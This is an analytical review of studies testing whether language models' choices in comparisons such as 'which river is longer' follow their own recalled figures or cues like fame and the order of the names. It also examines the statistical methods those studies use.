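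Pairs with one frequent and one rare entity are more useful. This model has both values for 54% of them and scores 77%, whether the frequent entity is larger or smaller. If a real model scores higher when the famous entity is larger, uneven recall of this simple kind can't explain the difference.

A model that lacks a town's population figure might produce a low estimate because the town rarely appears in its training text. A real comparison of the two figures would then favour the more famous town. To detect this, researchers need to see the model's figure for each entity as well as its final choice.

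## Comparing a model's choices with the numbers it recalls

Lehmann and colleagues test whether a model's choices agree with its own figures by asking it which of two rivers is longer and, in separate prompts, how long each river is. Suppose a model gives 2,850 km for the Danube and 6,600 km for the Nile, but names the Danube when asked which is longer. The lengths it recalls are accurate enough to answer correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the mistake.

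### The questions and the models

The test uses the ten attributes and the pairs of popular entities described earlier, with true values from Wikidata. A list of 1,000 cities gives about 2,000 pairs, including some with close values and some that are easy to compare.

Each pair appears in 12 prompts, covering six wordings with the names in both orders. For rivers, the wordings include "Which river is longer?" and "Which river extends a shorter distance?" Each prompt includes an instruction to reply with only a name, so the model can't write down the two lengths before choosing.

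To get the recalled values, the researchers ask the model about each entity in three wordings, such as "How many kilometers long is the Danube river?" The three answers can differ, so the researchers keep the one with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose words and digits the model assigned the highest probability on average.

The study covered ten open models from four families: Llama3 (1 and 8 billion parameters), OLMo2 (1, 7 and 32 billion), Qwen3 (1.7, 8 and 32 billion) and Mistral (7 and 24 billion). All ten date from 2024 or 2025 and are far weaker than today's leading models, so the results may not apply to those.

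### Three measures

Pairwise accuracy is the share of direct choices that are correct. Numerical accuracy is the share of questions for which the recalled values put the two entities in the correct order, even if those values are far from the true ones. For example, a model that gives 500 km and 900 km for rivers of 240 km and 310 km still counts as correct. Internal consistency is the share of direct choices that agree with the order of the recalled values, whether or not that order is correct.

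Suppose two invented rivers, the Alder and the Brill, are 310 km and 240 km long. A model recalls 290 km for the Alder and 250 km for the Brill, which puts them in the right order. Over the 12 comparison questions, it chooses correctly seven times and wrongly five times. The table also covers the case where the model makes the same 12 choices but recalls 230 km for the Alder.

| Recalled lengths | Numerical accuracy | Pairwise accuracy | Internal consistency |
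|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 290 km, Brill 250 km | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| Alder 230 km, Brill 250 km | 0% | 58% | 42% |

In the first row, the model recalls good numbers but still gets five questions wrong. In the second, all seven of its correct choices contradict the numbers it recalls, so low internal consistency doesn't always mean the model failed to use what it knew.

When a choice and the recalled numbers disagree, exactly one of them is right (leaving aside pairs for which the model gives the same number twice). Let *b* be the share of questions on which only the numbers are right, and *c* the share on which only the choice is right. Then

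numerical accuracy − pairwise accuracy = *b* − *c*

1 − internal consistency = *b* + *c*

A hypothetical model with a numerical accuracy of 80%, a pairwise accuracy of 65% and an internal consistency of 65% has *b* = 25% and *c* = 10%. When its choice conflicts with the numbers it recalls, the numbers give the right answer in five out of seven cases.

Some agreement between the model's choices and its numbers is coincidence, as it was for the students who chose the city they had recognised faster. If the choices were independent of the numbers, the two would agree on 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59% of questions. The model's internal consistency of 65% is only six percentage points higher.

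### The numbers beat the choices

Lehmann and colleagues found that numerical accuracy was consistently and substantially higher than pairwise accuracy, so asking these models for both figures and comparing them would give more right answers than asking them to choose. The smallest models chose barely better than chance. The paper charts the accuracies but does not list the values.

Larger models made better direct choices but didn't always recall the numbers more accurately. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B recalled them more accurately than much larger models but chose less accurately, so knowing the values is evidently not enough to choose well.

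The smallest models may not be answering at random, even though their accuracy is near 50%. A model that always names the first river in the question gets exactly half of the answers right, because every pair appears in both orders. The models also tended to do worse when asked for the smaller entity, although the difference was negligible for Qwen3-32B. The number prompts name only one entity and don't ask for a larger or smaller one, so they avoid both problems. Part of the gap may therefore come from the form of comparison questions rather than from fame.

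Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked partly trained versions of the OLMo2 models which of two countries was larger. They then tested how well the answers could be predicted from the countries' true areas, how often their names had occurred in training so far, and their order in the question. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters briefly favoured the more frequent name and then settled into choosing by position. True area never came to predict their choices, but it began to predict those of the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion tokens of training and those of the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

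Chan and colleagues conclude that the two smaller models never learn the task. They didn't ask the models for the areas, though, so the errors could come either from failing to recall the areas or from not using them in the comparison. Lehmann's team found high numerical accuracy, which suggests that failed recall is not the whole explanation, at least for the attributes the team tested.

### Scoring one at a time or judging in pairs

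The advantage of asking about one entity at a time is a little surprising, because comparison tends to be easier when a model judges material in its prompt. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash generally matched human ratings of news items better when they compared two items than when they scored each one, by up to about four percentage points. The items were in the prompt, so the models didn't need to recall anything.

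Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2024), in *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs*, compared the two approaches without supplying the facts. They trained two versions of each of three models on Wikidata rankings. One judged pairs ("Is River Thames longer than Seine?"), and the other scored single entities ("Is River Thames among the longest rivers?"). On entities left out of training, the pairwise versions ordered 82–83% of pairs correctly and the single-entity versions 78–81%. Models of this size can evidently learn to choose well. But the single-entity score isn't a recalled length, and the training may have taught the models to use fame, so the result doesn't show that they learned to compare values.

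Kumar and colleagues also found that combining many pairwise judgements reduces their noise. When they ranked foods by six tastes, rankings built from 30 comparisons per food had an average rank correlation of 0.59 with trained assessors' ratings, compared with 0.50 for single scores.

Lehmann and colleagues keep only the number given with the highest confidence out of three but count each of the 12 choices separately, which may widen the gap between numbers and choices. If the 12 choices were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote (with ties broken at random) would be right about 75% of the time. Real choices are far from independent, but a vote across both orders of the names would cancel out a constant preference for the first name. It would be fairer to compare the numbers with the majority choice, and the gap might well be smaller.

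The advantage of numbers also seems to depend on the attribute. Attia and Chudziak (*Knowing Which, Not How Much*, 2026) asked seven models how much parties in Japan and South Korea emphasized issues such as welfare and the military in their manifestos. When asked which of four parties emphasized an issue most, the models were right 58.1% of the time, while always naming the same party would have scored at most 22.2%. They were right 22.4% of the time when rating one party's emphasis on a four-level scale, below the 37.9% for always giving the same level.

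The models' placements still contained information about order. When they placed a single party highest, they were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the direct choices on the same issues. Attia and Chudziak explain the contrast with Lehmann's results by noting that river lengths appear in text as numbers, whereas the share of a manifesto devoted to welfare almost never does, so the models would have had no learned figure to neglect. The explanation is plausible, but the 52.8% rests on only 36 cases, too few to rule out a sizeable gap in either direction.

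### Turning answers into data

Lehmann and colleagues used a program to extract a number from each answer. If an answer contained several numbers, the program kept the one closest to the true value, because models sometimes wrote "In 2023" before giving a population. But this rule uses the correct answer to choose which number counts as the model's estimate. If a town has 1,900 inhabitants and a model answers that it had 40,000 in 2023, the program keeps 2,023 and records a very accurate estimate.

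The rule does not help the direct choices in this way, so it tends to widen the gap in favour of the numbers. The size of this effect depends on how often answers contained several numbers, which may have been rare because the instructions asked for replies as short as possible. Repeating the analysis with only single-number answers would show how large the effect is.

They also dropped questions for which the program couldn't extract a number or a choice. Averaged over the attributes, this removed 11.4% of the questions for Llama3-8B and 6.2% for Mistral-7B, the two highest rates among the ten models. These are also the two models whose numbers looked better than those of much larger models. For Llama3-8B, nearly all of the failures were missing numbers, and on one attribute the rate reached 47.6%.

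If Llama3-8B failed to give numbers mainly for entities it had learned little about, dropping those pairs raised its numerical accuracy relative to models that always guessed. For example, a model that is right on 80% of the remaining pairs, and would have been right on half of the missing ones, has a true numerical accuracy of about 77%. This explanation fits Mistral-7B less well, because most of its failures were missing choices. The three largest models also ran with their weights rounded to 8 bits to save memory, which may have slightly reduced their accuracy. The ranking of models by numerical accuracy is therefore only a rough guide. The gap within each model is more reliable, because all three measures use the same questions.

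Extracting a model's choices from its answers can also introduce errors. Attia and Chudziak checked how often a model's choice of the party with the most emphasis agreed with its own placements. Agreement was 86.2% when the models ended their answers with a labelled verdict, but fell to 58.0% when they wrote only prose and a program searched it for the verdict. In about a quarter of the responses, the program picked the same party as having both the most and the least emphasis.

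Lehmann's models only had to reply with one of two names, so misreadings are probably much rarer there. Any that did occur would lower internal consistency and pull pairwise accuracy towards 50%, making the models' choices appear to agree with their recalled numbers less often than they do.

### Did both prompts ask for the same number?

For cities, the number prompts specified the population including the metropolitan area, while the comparison questions, about which city had the larger population, did not mention the metropolitan area. San Antonio has more people than San Diego within its city limits, but fewer in its metropolitan area. A model that recalled all four figures accurately could correctly choose San Antonio and still count as inconsistent.

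This lowers internal consistency for cities but doesn't explain why the recalled numbers were more accurate than the choices. Wikidata usually gives the population within the city limits, so asking for the metropolitan population should have made the numbers less accurate. It also affects only one of the ten attributes.

A more general difficulty is that recalled numbers vary with the wording. Lehmann and colleagues measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the three answers by their mean. Answers of 80, 100 and 120 km, for instance, give a ratio of about 0.16. The ratio tended to be higher in smaller models, but large models weren't immune. Asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave 2,160 m for Mount Davis, but when it wrote out its reasoning for a comparison it used 1,482 m. (The true figure is 979 m.)

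The recalled value is one of several numbers that a model might produce for the same quantity. A model could retrieve two values while answering a comparison question, compare them correctly, and still choose an answer that contradicts the values it gives elsewhere.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, provide evidence against a simple version of the idea that a model compares hidden numbers different from those it states. Under that version, the model has a fixed score for each item and adds random error of the same typical size to every score. If it usually ranks city A above B and B above C, it should then rank A above C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. They repeatedly asked seven open models to compare the populations of 50 American cities, covering every pair. The models broke this rule more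 often than chance would allow, even when the wording and the order of the names stayed the same.

That rules out a single list with equal errors, but a model's errors are unlikely to be equal. Suppose its figure for an obscure city averages 120,000 but varies widely, while its figures for two well-known cities stay close to 110,000 and 100,000. It will almost always rank the 110,000 city above the 100,000 one, but it will rank the obscure city above either of them only slightly more than half the time. This breaks the rule even though the model compares numbers every time.

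### What a mismatch shows

Models sometimes make choices that contradict the numbers they give when asked for them separately. Those numbers were right more often than the choices, so the models could have answered more questions correctly by using them. The possible effects of parsing and wording make the size of this accuracy gap uncertain, but they seem unlikely to account for all of it.

A model's choice can contradict the numbers it recalls for reasons other than fame. If a model gives 290 km for the Alder and 250 km for the Brill but names the Brill as longer, it may have chosen the Brill because that river is better known, because it came first in the question, or because the model used a different pair of lengths when choosing. To isolate the effect of fame, researchers have to vary it while holding the order of the names and the accuracy of the recalled numbers constant.

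A mismatch also doesn't show that the model failed to retrieve the two lengths when it compared them, since it may have retrieved both and been influenced by something else.

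## Experiments that separate fame from true size

Because researchers can't change how famous a river is, Lehmann and colleagues isolate the effect of fame by selecting a subset of the questions they have already asked. In this subset, fame is no longer correlated with the other factors that might influence a model's answers.

### The balanced subset

They give every question four yes-or-no codes:

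- **Popularity:** does the entity with the higher true value also have more page views?
- **Order:** does that entity come first in the question?
- **Association:** does it score higher for association with words such as "longest"?
- **Own numbers:** do the model's recalled values put the two entities in the right order?

In the invented river example, the Alder is 310 km long and the Brill 240 km, and the model's recalled lengths are 290 km and 250 km. The Brill is both better known and closer to the big words. The question "Which river is longer, the Alder or the Brill?" is therefore coded no for fame, yes for recalled length, no for closeness to the big words, and yes for order. Swapping the two names changes only the order code, which becomes no.

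Four codes make 16 combinations. For each wording of the question, Lehmann and colleagues find the combination with the fewest questions, draw that many from each of the other 15, and discard the rest. For Qwen3-32B, this left 3,872 of 18,322 river questions, or about 40 per combination in each wording.

In the resulting balanced subset, each cue points to the correct answer in exactly half of the questions. A model that knew no populations and always chose the more famous city would score 50% on the balanced city questions, compared with 63% on the full set.

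The cues are also independent of each other, which matters more for measuring the effect of fame. Imagine a model that pays no attention to fame but is swayed by association. It answers 70% of questions correctly when association favours the truth and 50% when association opposes it. Famous rivers tend to have the stronger association with big words, so among 1,000 questions the two cues usually agree:

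| Fame | Association | Questions | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the truth | Favours the truth | 400 | 70% | 280 |
| Favours the truth | Opposes the truth | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Opposes the truth | Favours the truth | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| Opposes the truth | Opposes the truth | 400 | 50% | 200 |

The model gets 330 of 500 questions right (66%) when fame favours the truth and 270 of 500 (54%) when fame opposes it, but none of this gap is due to fame. Balancing the two groups by number doesn't remove the gap, because fame already favours the truth in exactly half of the questions. Keeping 100 questions from each row does remove it, and the model then scores 60% in both cases.

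### Risk ratios and E-values

Lehmann and colleagues measure the effect of each cue with a risk ratio, a statistic they take from epidemiology:

risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the truth / accuracy when the cue opposes the truth

The ratio of a model's accuracy when fame points to the correct answer to its accuracy when fame points to the wrong one is 1 if fame makes no difference. If the model is right 60% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, the ratio is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2. This is a small effect. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model gives the answer that fame points to 55% of the time overall.

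Balancing removes the influence of the four coded cues on each other, but it can't do anything about a cue that nobody coded. To judge how worrying this is, Lehmann and colleagues use the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017 for medical studies without random assignment. Suppose some hidden factor is *a* times as common when fame favours the truth as when it opposes it, and makes a correct answer *b* times as likely. At most, such a factor can produce a false risk ratio of

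*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1).

The E-value is the strength that *a* and *b* would both need for the hidden factor to explain the whole effect. Setting the two equal and solving gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

where RR is the observed risk ratio. For 1.2 this is 1.2 + √0.24, or about 1.69. A hidden factor would have to be about 1.7 times as common in the questions where fame favours the truth, and would also have to make correct answers about 1.7 times as likely. A factor with a weaker link on one side would need a stronger one on the other.

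### The size of each effect

Lehmann and colleagues report these ratios for their ten models:

| Cue | Risk ratio | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mention order | Nearly 2 for Qwen3-1.7B | The strongest surface cue in every model |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 | Present in small and large models |
| Association with size words | About 1.05 to 1.15 | The weakest cue, also present at all sizes |
| The model's own numbers | About 1.5 in the largest models | Weaker than order in most small and mid-sized models |

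So fame affects the choice even when the questions balance it against the model's own numbers, but the effect is modest. At ratios of 1.1 and 1.25, a model that is right half the time when fame opposes the truth gives the answer fame points to in about 53% and 56% of questions.

Lehmann and colleagues report E-values of about 1.1 to 1.6 for popularity and association, which don't quite fit these ratios. The formula yields 1.43 to 1.81 for popularity ratios between 1.1 and 1.25, though their E-value of 3.28 for order in Qwen3-1.7B matches a ratio just under 2. The reason for the discrepancy isn't clear, but if the ratios are right, the popularity effect is somewhat more robust than the stated range suggests.

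It is tempting to line up the models by size and ask whether fame matters less to the larger ones. The ratios can't answer this. If *p*₀ is a model's accuracy when fame opposes the truth, and Δ is the number of points it gains when fame favours the truth, then

risk ratio = 1 + Δ/*p*₀.

A gain of 10 points gives a ratio of 1.2 for a model that starts at 50%, but only 1.125 for one that starts at 80%. A model that starts at 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11 however much it relies on fame. For this reason, Lehmann and colleagues warn against comparing ratios across models.

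The warning applies especially to the ratio for a model's own numbers, because those numbers are wrong on different questions for different models. They still describe this ratio as growing with scale and conclude that larger models rely more on their own knowledge. They have other evidence for that conclusion, but the ratios alone don't establish it.

The ratios also don't describe ordinary questions, because the model's own numbers are wrong half of the time in the balanced subset, far more often than usual. A hypothetical model might answer correctly 70% of the time when its numbers are right, regardless of fame. When its numbers are wrong, it might answer correctly 50% of the time if fame favors the correct answer and 35% if fame favors the wrong one. Its popularity ratio would be 60/52.5, or 1.14, in the balanced subset, but 66/63, or 1.05, on a set of questions where its numbers are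 right 80% of the time. A model that falls back on fame only when its numbers are poor will therefore look more dependent on fame in this test than in normal use.

### "Famous means bigger" or "name the famous one"?

A model might infer from the Nile's fame that the Nile must be long, or it might have the cruder habit of producing the famous name whatever the question. The two habits part ways only when the question asks for the shorter river:

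| Question | A model that treats famous as bigger names | A model that names the famous one names |
|---|---|---|
| Which river is longer? | The famous river | The famous river |
| Which river is shorter? | The obscure river | The famous river |

Inferring size from fame is a crude way to answer the question, much like the inference Goldstein and Gigerenzer's German students made about San Diego, but producing the famous name regardless of the question isn't an attempt to answer it. This difference matters when judging whether a model has bypassed its knowledge.

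Lehmann and colleagues' ratios pool both kinds of question, which hides the cruder habit of always naming the more famous option. If the more famous river is longer, a model with this habit is right when asked which river is longer and wrong when asked which is shorter. If the more famous river is shorter, the reverse is true. The model scores 50% either way, so its popularity ratio is exactly 1.

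The ratios of 1.1 to 1.25 therefore can't come from the cruder habit alone. They show that the models favour the famous name more when asked for the larger entity than when asked for the smaller, but not how common the cruder habit is. The three imaginary models below have no information about river lengths, and all have the same ratio.

| Names the famous river when asked for the longer | Names the famous river when asked for the shorter | Accuracy when fame favours the truth | Accuracy when fame opposes the truth | Risk ratio |
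|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 55% | 45% | 1.22 |
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 45% | 1.22 |
| 70% | 60% | 55% | 45% | 1.22 |

The model in the top row treats famous as bigger and has no other bias. The model in the bottom row names the famous river most of the time, even when asked for the shorter one. The pooled popularity ratio does not distinguish the two models, but reporting it separately for "longer" and "shorter" questions would. Lehmann and colleagues report accuracy separately for the two kinds of question, but not the effect of fame.

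This also complicates the finding that order is the strongest surface cue. A habit of naming the first river would cancel out in the same way, because it helps on "longer" questions exactly where it hurts on "shorter" ones. But for order, Lehmann and colleagues invert any ratio below 1 (0.5 becomes 2), since models differ in which position they prefer. If they do this for each wording before averaging, a habit of naming the first river counts in full, while a habit of naming the famous one still cancels out. The comparison would then understate the effect of fame relative to order, though order might well be the stronger cue anyway.

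#### What the polarity results can say

A question's polarity is whether it asks for the larger or the smaller entity. As noted earlier, the models tend to do worse when asked for the smaller, though the gap shrinks as models get larger and is negligible for Qwen3-32B. A habit of naming the more famous city would produce such a gap on city questions. If a model gave a fifth of its answers out of this habit and the rest were equally accurate on both kinds of question, the model would score about 5 points lower when asked for the smaller city.

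Chemical elements provide a check on this explanation, because the famous elements usually have the *lower* atomic numbers. The cruder habit would therefore make that model about 10 points better when asked for the lower atomic number. Lehmann and colleagues describe the preference for "larger" questions as general and don't discuss the elements separately. If the elements show the same preference, the cruder habit can't be the main cause of the gap, and a general difficulty with words such as "smaller" and "lower" would be a better explanation.

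Chan and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though it comes from models still in training. They asked OLMo2-32B nine kinds of comparison question, each in both directions, for 18 variants in total. As with country areas, they fitted a formula that predicts the model's choices from the frequency of the names, their order and the true values. They then removed each factor in turn and measured how much worse the predictions became. After 9 billion tokens of training, frequency mattered most in 15 of the 18 variants, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or earlier entity.

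Chan and colleagues infer that the model was following frequency rather than showing partial knowledge of the task, because the more frequent name is usually the wrong answer to a "smaller" question. But their measure shows only how much frequency helps to predict the choice, not whether the model favors the more or the less frequent name. A model that consistently named the rarer country when asked for the smaller one would get the same high value.

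Early in training, a simple habit of favoring common words is still the likelier explanation. Chan and colleagues count the name with the higher probability as the model's choice, and a model that has barely begun training gives common words a higher probability in almost any context. The fully trained models that Lehmann's team tested must have moved at least partly beyond this habit, because otherwise their pooled ratios would be 1.

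### Other explanations for the popularity ratio

The most obvious uncoded factor is the gap between the two true values. Where fame loosely tracks length, the shorter river is more famous mainly in pairs with similar lengths. Pairs in which the longer river is more famous will therefore tend to have wider gaps and be easier, so a model could do better on them without using fame. Balancing the model's own numbers removes some of this difference, but those numbers are coded only as right or wrong, regardless of the margin.

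Differences in difficulty can produce a false effect of fame. Suppose a model gets 70% of easy pairs and 50% of hard pairs right, and easy pairs make up 60% of the questions where fame favours the truth and 40% of those where it opposes it. The model's accuracy is then 62% when fame favours the truth and 58% when it opposes it, a ratio of 1.07. Differences in difficulty of that size could account for much of a ratio of 1.1 but not for a ratio of 1.25. Matching the pairs on the size of the gap would settle whether difficulty explains the result.

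A subtler explanation is that the numbers Lehmann and colleagues balance aren't necessarily the ones a model uses when it compares, since models give different figures for the same river in different prompts. Suppose a model always compares two figures but tends to underestimate the size of obscure towns. When it compares, its figures are in the right order 85% of the time if the famous town is larger and 65% of the time if the famous town is smaller.

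If the figures a model gives in separate prompts were unrelated to the ones it compares, balancing the first set would change nothing, and the popularity ratio would be 85/65, or 1.31. The two sets are surely related, which makes the false effect smaller. But if they don't match exactly, some of the popularity ratio may come from models that did recall two values and compare them.

How much a model knows about an entity also varies with the entity's fame, in ways that differ between models and that a yes-or-no code misses. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities into three levels of popularity and measured the share of facts about them that each model could produce. GPT-5.4 produced 0.34 of the facts at the lower two levels and 0.47 at the highest, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 0.69 to 0.62. For DeepSeek V3.2, both figures rose with popularity. Llama 4 Scout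 produced about 0.09 of the facts at every level. The test measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about an entity, so its results apply more to well-documented entities than to those many people read about.

### Limits of the selection

The popularity code records only which entity has more page views. A river with 1% more views than the other river in its pair counts the same as one with a thousand times as many, so the ratio includes pairs so close in views that fame could hardly matter. Page views are also an imperfect measure of how familiar a name is to a model. If they identified the more familiar name in only three quarters of pairs, and the errors were unrelated to anything else, a true ratio of 1.2 would be measured as 1.10.

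Both problems tend to hide an effect of fame, and so may the choice of entities, which all come from lists of the most viewed rivers, cities and so on. The balanced subset has no pairs that match a world-famous city with a village few people have looked up. Such pairs might produce a larger effect, or they might not, since the model might know too little about the village to be influenced by anything else.

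The selection leaves very few questions for some attributes. For eight of the ten models, fewer than 100 of roughly 4,700 country questions remained, including 90 for Llama3-1B. For Mistral-24B, 60 of 828 questions about peppers remained. With 48 questions on each side, a difference of 10 percentage points is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Lehmann and colleagues say that enough questions remain everywhere for narrow confidence intervals. That is believable for cities, where at least 4,800 questions remained for every model, but not for countries taken alone.

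The smallest subsets aren't fully balanced either. Equal numbers from 16 combinations must add up to a multiple of 16, and 90 isn't one. The same is true of 15 of the 100 model-attribute pairs, nearly all of them involving countries, peppers or chemical elements. Perhaps some of the 16 combinations contained no questions. Cities, rivers, mountains, buildings, stadiums and universities don't have this problem, so the effects there deserve more trust.

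### Who is older?

Age would make a particularly useful test. Fame is at least weak evidence that a city is populous, but it has no obvious connection to when a person was born, since famous people include both long-dead philosophers and living singers. If a model strongly favoured the more famous name in both "Who was born earlier?" and "Who was born later?", that would suggest it picks famous names regardless of the question.

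Lehmann and colleagues seem to have collected data on birth dates, although these aren't among their ten attributes. The appendix lists "youngest", "recent" and "modern" as the words for high values and "oldest", "ancient" and "historic" for low ones. It also lists how many birth-date questions were kept for each model, from 2,352 for Mistral-24B to 28,608 for OLMo2-7B. Most models started with nearly 90,000, several times as many as for any other attribute. But the paper omits birth dates from its lists of prompts and its table of cue alignment, and its discussion gives no result for them.

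The best evidence on age comparisons comes from Chan and colleagues, who asked models to complete sentences such as "Between the two people Socrates and Barack Obama, the one born more recently is". They retrained OLMo2-1B from scratch for 1,000 steps to study early learning. At all five points they tested, the frequency of the names predicted the model's choices better than their order or the true birth years did. The formula for predicting those choices was 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate without frequency.

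That influence didn't last in the larger model. After 84 billion tokens, OLMo2-32B named whichever person came second in 72.5% of pairs, so swapping the names reversed its answer. It named the right person in both orders in 19.5% of pairs and the wrong one in both orders in 7.9%. If fame still had an effect, it could have decided only a small share of the answers. These results come from early in training and don't show what a finished model does when asked who is older.

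*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) includes a set of names that could be used for a cleaner test. The names belong to four groups of 100 people, ranging from names that occur at least 2,000 times in a sample of web text to names that occur between 5 and 19 times. The groups are matched on birth dates; for example, the eighteenth person in each was born on 27 September 1972. The paper used the names to test recall of a single person's birthday. In a comparison question, a researcher could replace a famous person with an obscure one born on the same day and see whether the model's choice changes. The age gap would stay the same, so it could not make one pair easier than the other.

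### Attempts to repeat the result

No one appears to have repeated the balanced test, either on the same models or on models released in 2026. In multiple-choice experiments on 22 models, Abdallah and colleagues also found that models tended to favour popular options, but they didn't ask the models to compare quantities. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) includes 9,668 yes-or-no comparisons that use both "larger" and "smaller", which would suit a study of polarity. However, its questions leave out obscure entities, which removes much of the variation in fame.

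Chan and colleagues come closest to replicating Lehmann and colleagues' study, with useful differences in method. They measure fame by counts in the training text instead of page views, use the ratio of the two counts instead of a yes-or-no code, and account for the other factors with a formula instead of discarding questions. Both studies find that familiarity and order affect the choice.

The effect of order can persist late into training. After the main stage of training, OLMo2-32B was asked which of two universities had more students, and in 37.2% of pairs it chose the first one listed in both orders. When it compared the areas of countries, its choice depended on the order in only about 13% of pairs, and it was right in both orders in 78%. This fits the general finding that order is a strong cue, and shows how much its strength varies with the attribute.

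Chan and colleagues also changed how famous the names are, which can't be done by selecting questions. They trained small models of 163 million parameters from scratch on about a billion tokens, including about a million (0.1%) in added sentences that state the answers to comparisons. In one version of the training text, countries occurred about as unevenly as they normally do, and the most frequent country appeared 6,800 times as often as the rarest. In another, they chose passages that mention countries about equally often, which cut this ratio to 65 or less.

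The small models trained on the uneven text went through an early phase of choosing the country mentioned more often, for both area and economic output. With the evened-out text, this phase was much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the added comparison sentences were also even. The models also learned to choose by the true values sooner. For birth years, the added sentences mattered more than the ordinary text, perhaps because ordinary text rarely mentions most people.

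This is the strongest evidence that exposure in training causes the preference, because the researchers changed the exposure themselves. The evidence has two limitations. Evening out the mentions also changes the text's subject matter, since it means dropping pages on American politics and adding pages on countries that are seldom in the news. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 163 million parameters.

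The early phase was also brief, peaking after 200 of 7,560 training steps and fading by about step 1,000. Some of the preference seemed to last longer, since late in training the models trained on the uneven text were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country. But frequently mentioned countries tend to be large (the correlation between mentions and area is 0.62 on a logarithmic scale), so these may again have been the pairs with the widest gaps in area.

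## Which pairs are decided by surface cues, and what written reasoning changes

The balanced test shows how strongly each cue affects a model's choices on average, but not which questions the cues decide. To find out, Lehmann and colleagues predict every choice twice, once from the model's own recalled numbers and once from surface cues alone.

### Predicting choices from cues alone

The cue predictions come from a logistic regression, a formula that turns a few facts about a question into the probability of a particular answer. Here the answer is the first of the two names:

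P(first name) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b₀* + *b₁F* + *b₂W*))

*F* is 1 if the first entity has more page views than the second, and 0 if it has fewer. *W* works the same way for association with size words. Lehmann and colleagues fit the three *b* values separately for each model, attribute and wording, and score the formula on questions they didn't use for fitting.

The formula has no separate term for position, so any position bias is captured by *b₀*. Suppose the fit gives *b₀* = −0.4, *b₁* = 1 and *b₂* = 0.2. The chance of naming the first entity is 69% when it leads on both cues and 40% when it trails on both. These figures would add up to 100% without a position bias, so the extra 9 points show a bias towards the first name.

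Averaged over the ten attributes, the formula correctly predicts 59% of Llama3-1B's choices, 70% of OLMo2-7B's and 65% of Qwen3-32B's. It predicts the smallest models' choices better than their own numbers do. The numbers are usually the better predictor for larger models, though the cues remain competitive.

The cues are correlated with the truth, so even a model that ignored them and answered every question correctly would be partly predictable from them. The 65% therefore can't be read as the share of choices that cues decide. As a benchmark, the second column of the table shows how predictable such a model would be for each attribute. This is the cue alignment of whichever cue is the better guide or, for elements, the share of pairs in which the less famous name has the higher atomic number.

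| Attribute | Flawless model | Llama3-1B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements, atomic number | 76% | 53% | 72% | 75% |
| Countries, population | 68% | 62% | 81% | 70% |
| Stadiums, capacity | 65% | 57% | 62% | 69% |
| Cities, population | 63% | 60% | 75% | 68% |
| Peppers, heat | 61% | 62% | 63% | 57% |
| Rivers, length | 61% | 64% | 67% | 65% |
| Universities, students | 61% | 60% | 62% | 62% |
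| People, followers | 58% | 55% | 80% | 60% |
| Mountains, elevation | 56% | 56% | 65% | 64% |
| Buildings, height | 55% | 57% | 71% | 64% |
| **Average** | **62%** | **59%** | **70%** | **65%** |

Qwen3-32B is about 3 points more predictable than a model that never used a cue, so the 65% is weak evidence that cues influence its answers. OLMo2-7B is 8 points more predictable than such a model on average, and 22 points more predictable on comparisons of social-media followers.

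Fame may have little to do with OLMo2-7B's score, because Lehmann and colleagues find a strong position bias in that model. If a model named the first entity in 70% of questions regardless of the names, the formula would predict 70% of its choices. The model's own numbers would predict only 50%, since every pair appears in both orders. The cues would therefore predict 20 percentage points more of the choices, even though fame played no part. A fairer comparison would fit position first, and then measure how much fame and the recalled numbers each improve the predictions.

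### Four kinds of choice

Comparing each choice with both predictions gives four possible outcomes. The examples below reuse the invented rivers from earlier, the Alder and the Brill. The model recalls a greater length for the Alder, but the Brill is better known.

| Which river is longer? | Numbers favour | Cues favour | Model names | Choice agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder or Brill | Alder | Brill | Alder | Numbers only |
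| Alder or Brill | Alder | Brill | Brill | Cues only |
| Danube or Nile | Nile | Nile | Nile | Both |
| Danube or Nile | Nile | Nile | Danube | Neither |

Lehmann and colleagues treat a choice that matches only the numbers as a sign of numerical reasoning, and a choice that matches only the surface cues as a sign of a shortcut. A choice that matches both is ambiguous, and one that matches neither suggests noise or a cue they left out.

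Llama3-1B and OLMo2-1B make more cues-only choices than numbers-only choices, and the larger models do the reverse. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B often make choices that match the cues but contradict their own numbers, which helps explain why they choose so poorly despite recalling numbers so well.

Choices that agree with neither the numbers nor the cues are rare except in the smallest model, and Lehmann and colleagues conclude that numbers and cues explain most of what the models do. But random choices would also often agree with at least one of the two. If the numbers and the cues favoured the same entity in half of the questions, a model choosing at random would agree with at least one of them 75% of the time.

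They also find that numbers-only choices are usually right and cues-only choices usually wrong. Much of this follows from the definitions, because a cues-only choice contradicts the recalled numbers and so is right only when those numbers are wrong. Suppose the numbers and cues conflict on 1,000 questions and the numbers are right on 800. If the model followed its numbers at random, its numbers-only choices would be right 80% of the time and its cues-only choices 20%. The two percentages add to more than 100% only if the model follows its numbers more often when they are right. For instance, if it followed them on 640 of the 800 questions where they are right and 80 of the 200 where they are wrong, the percentages would be 89% and 43%.

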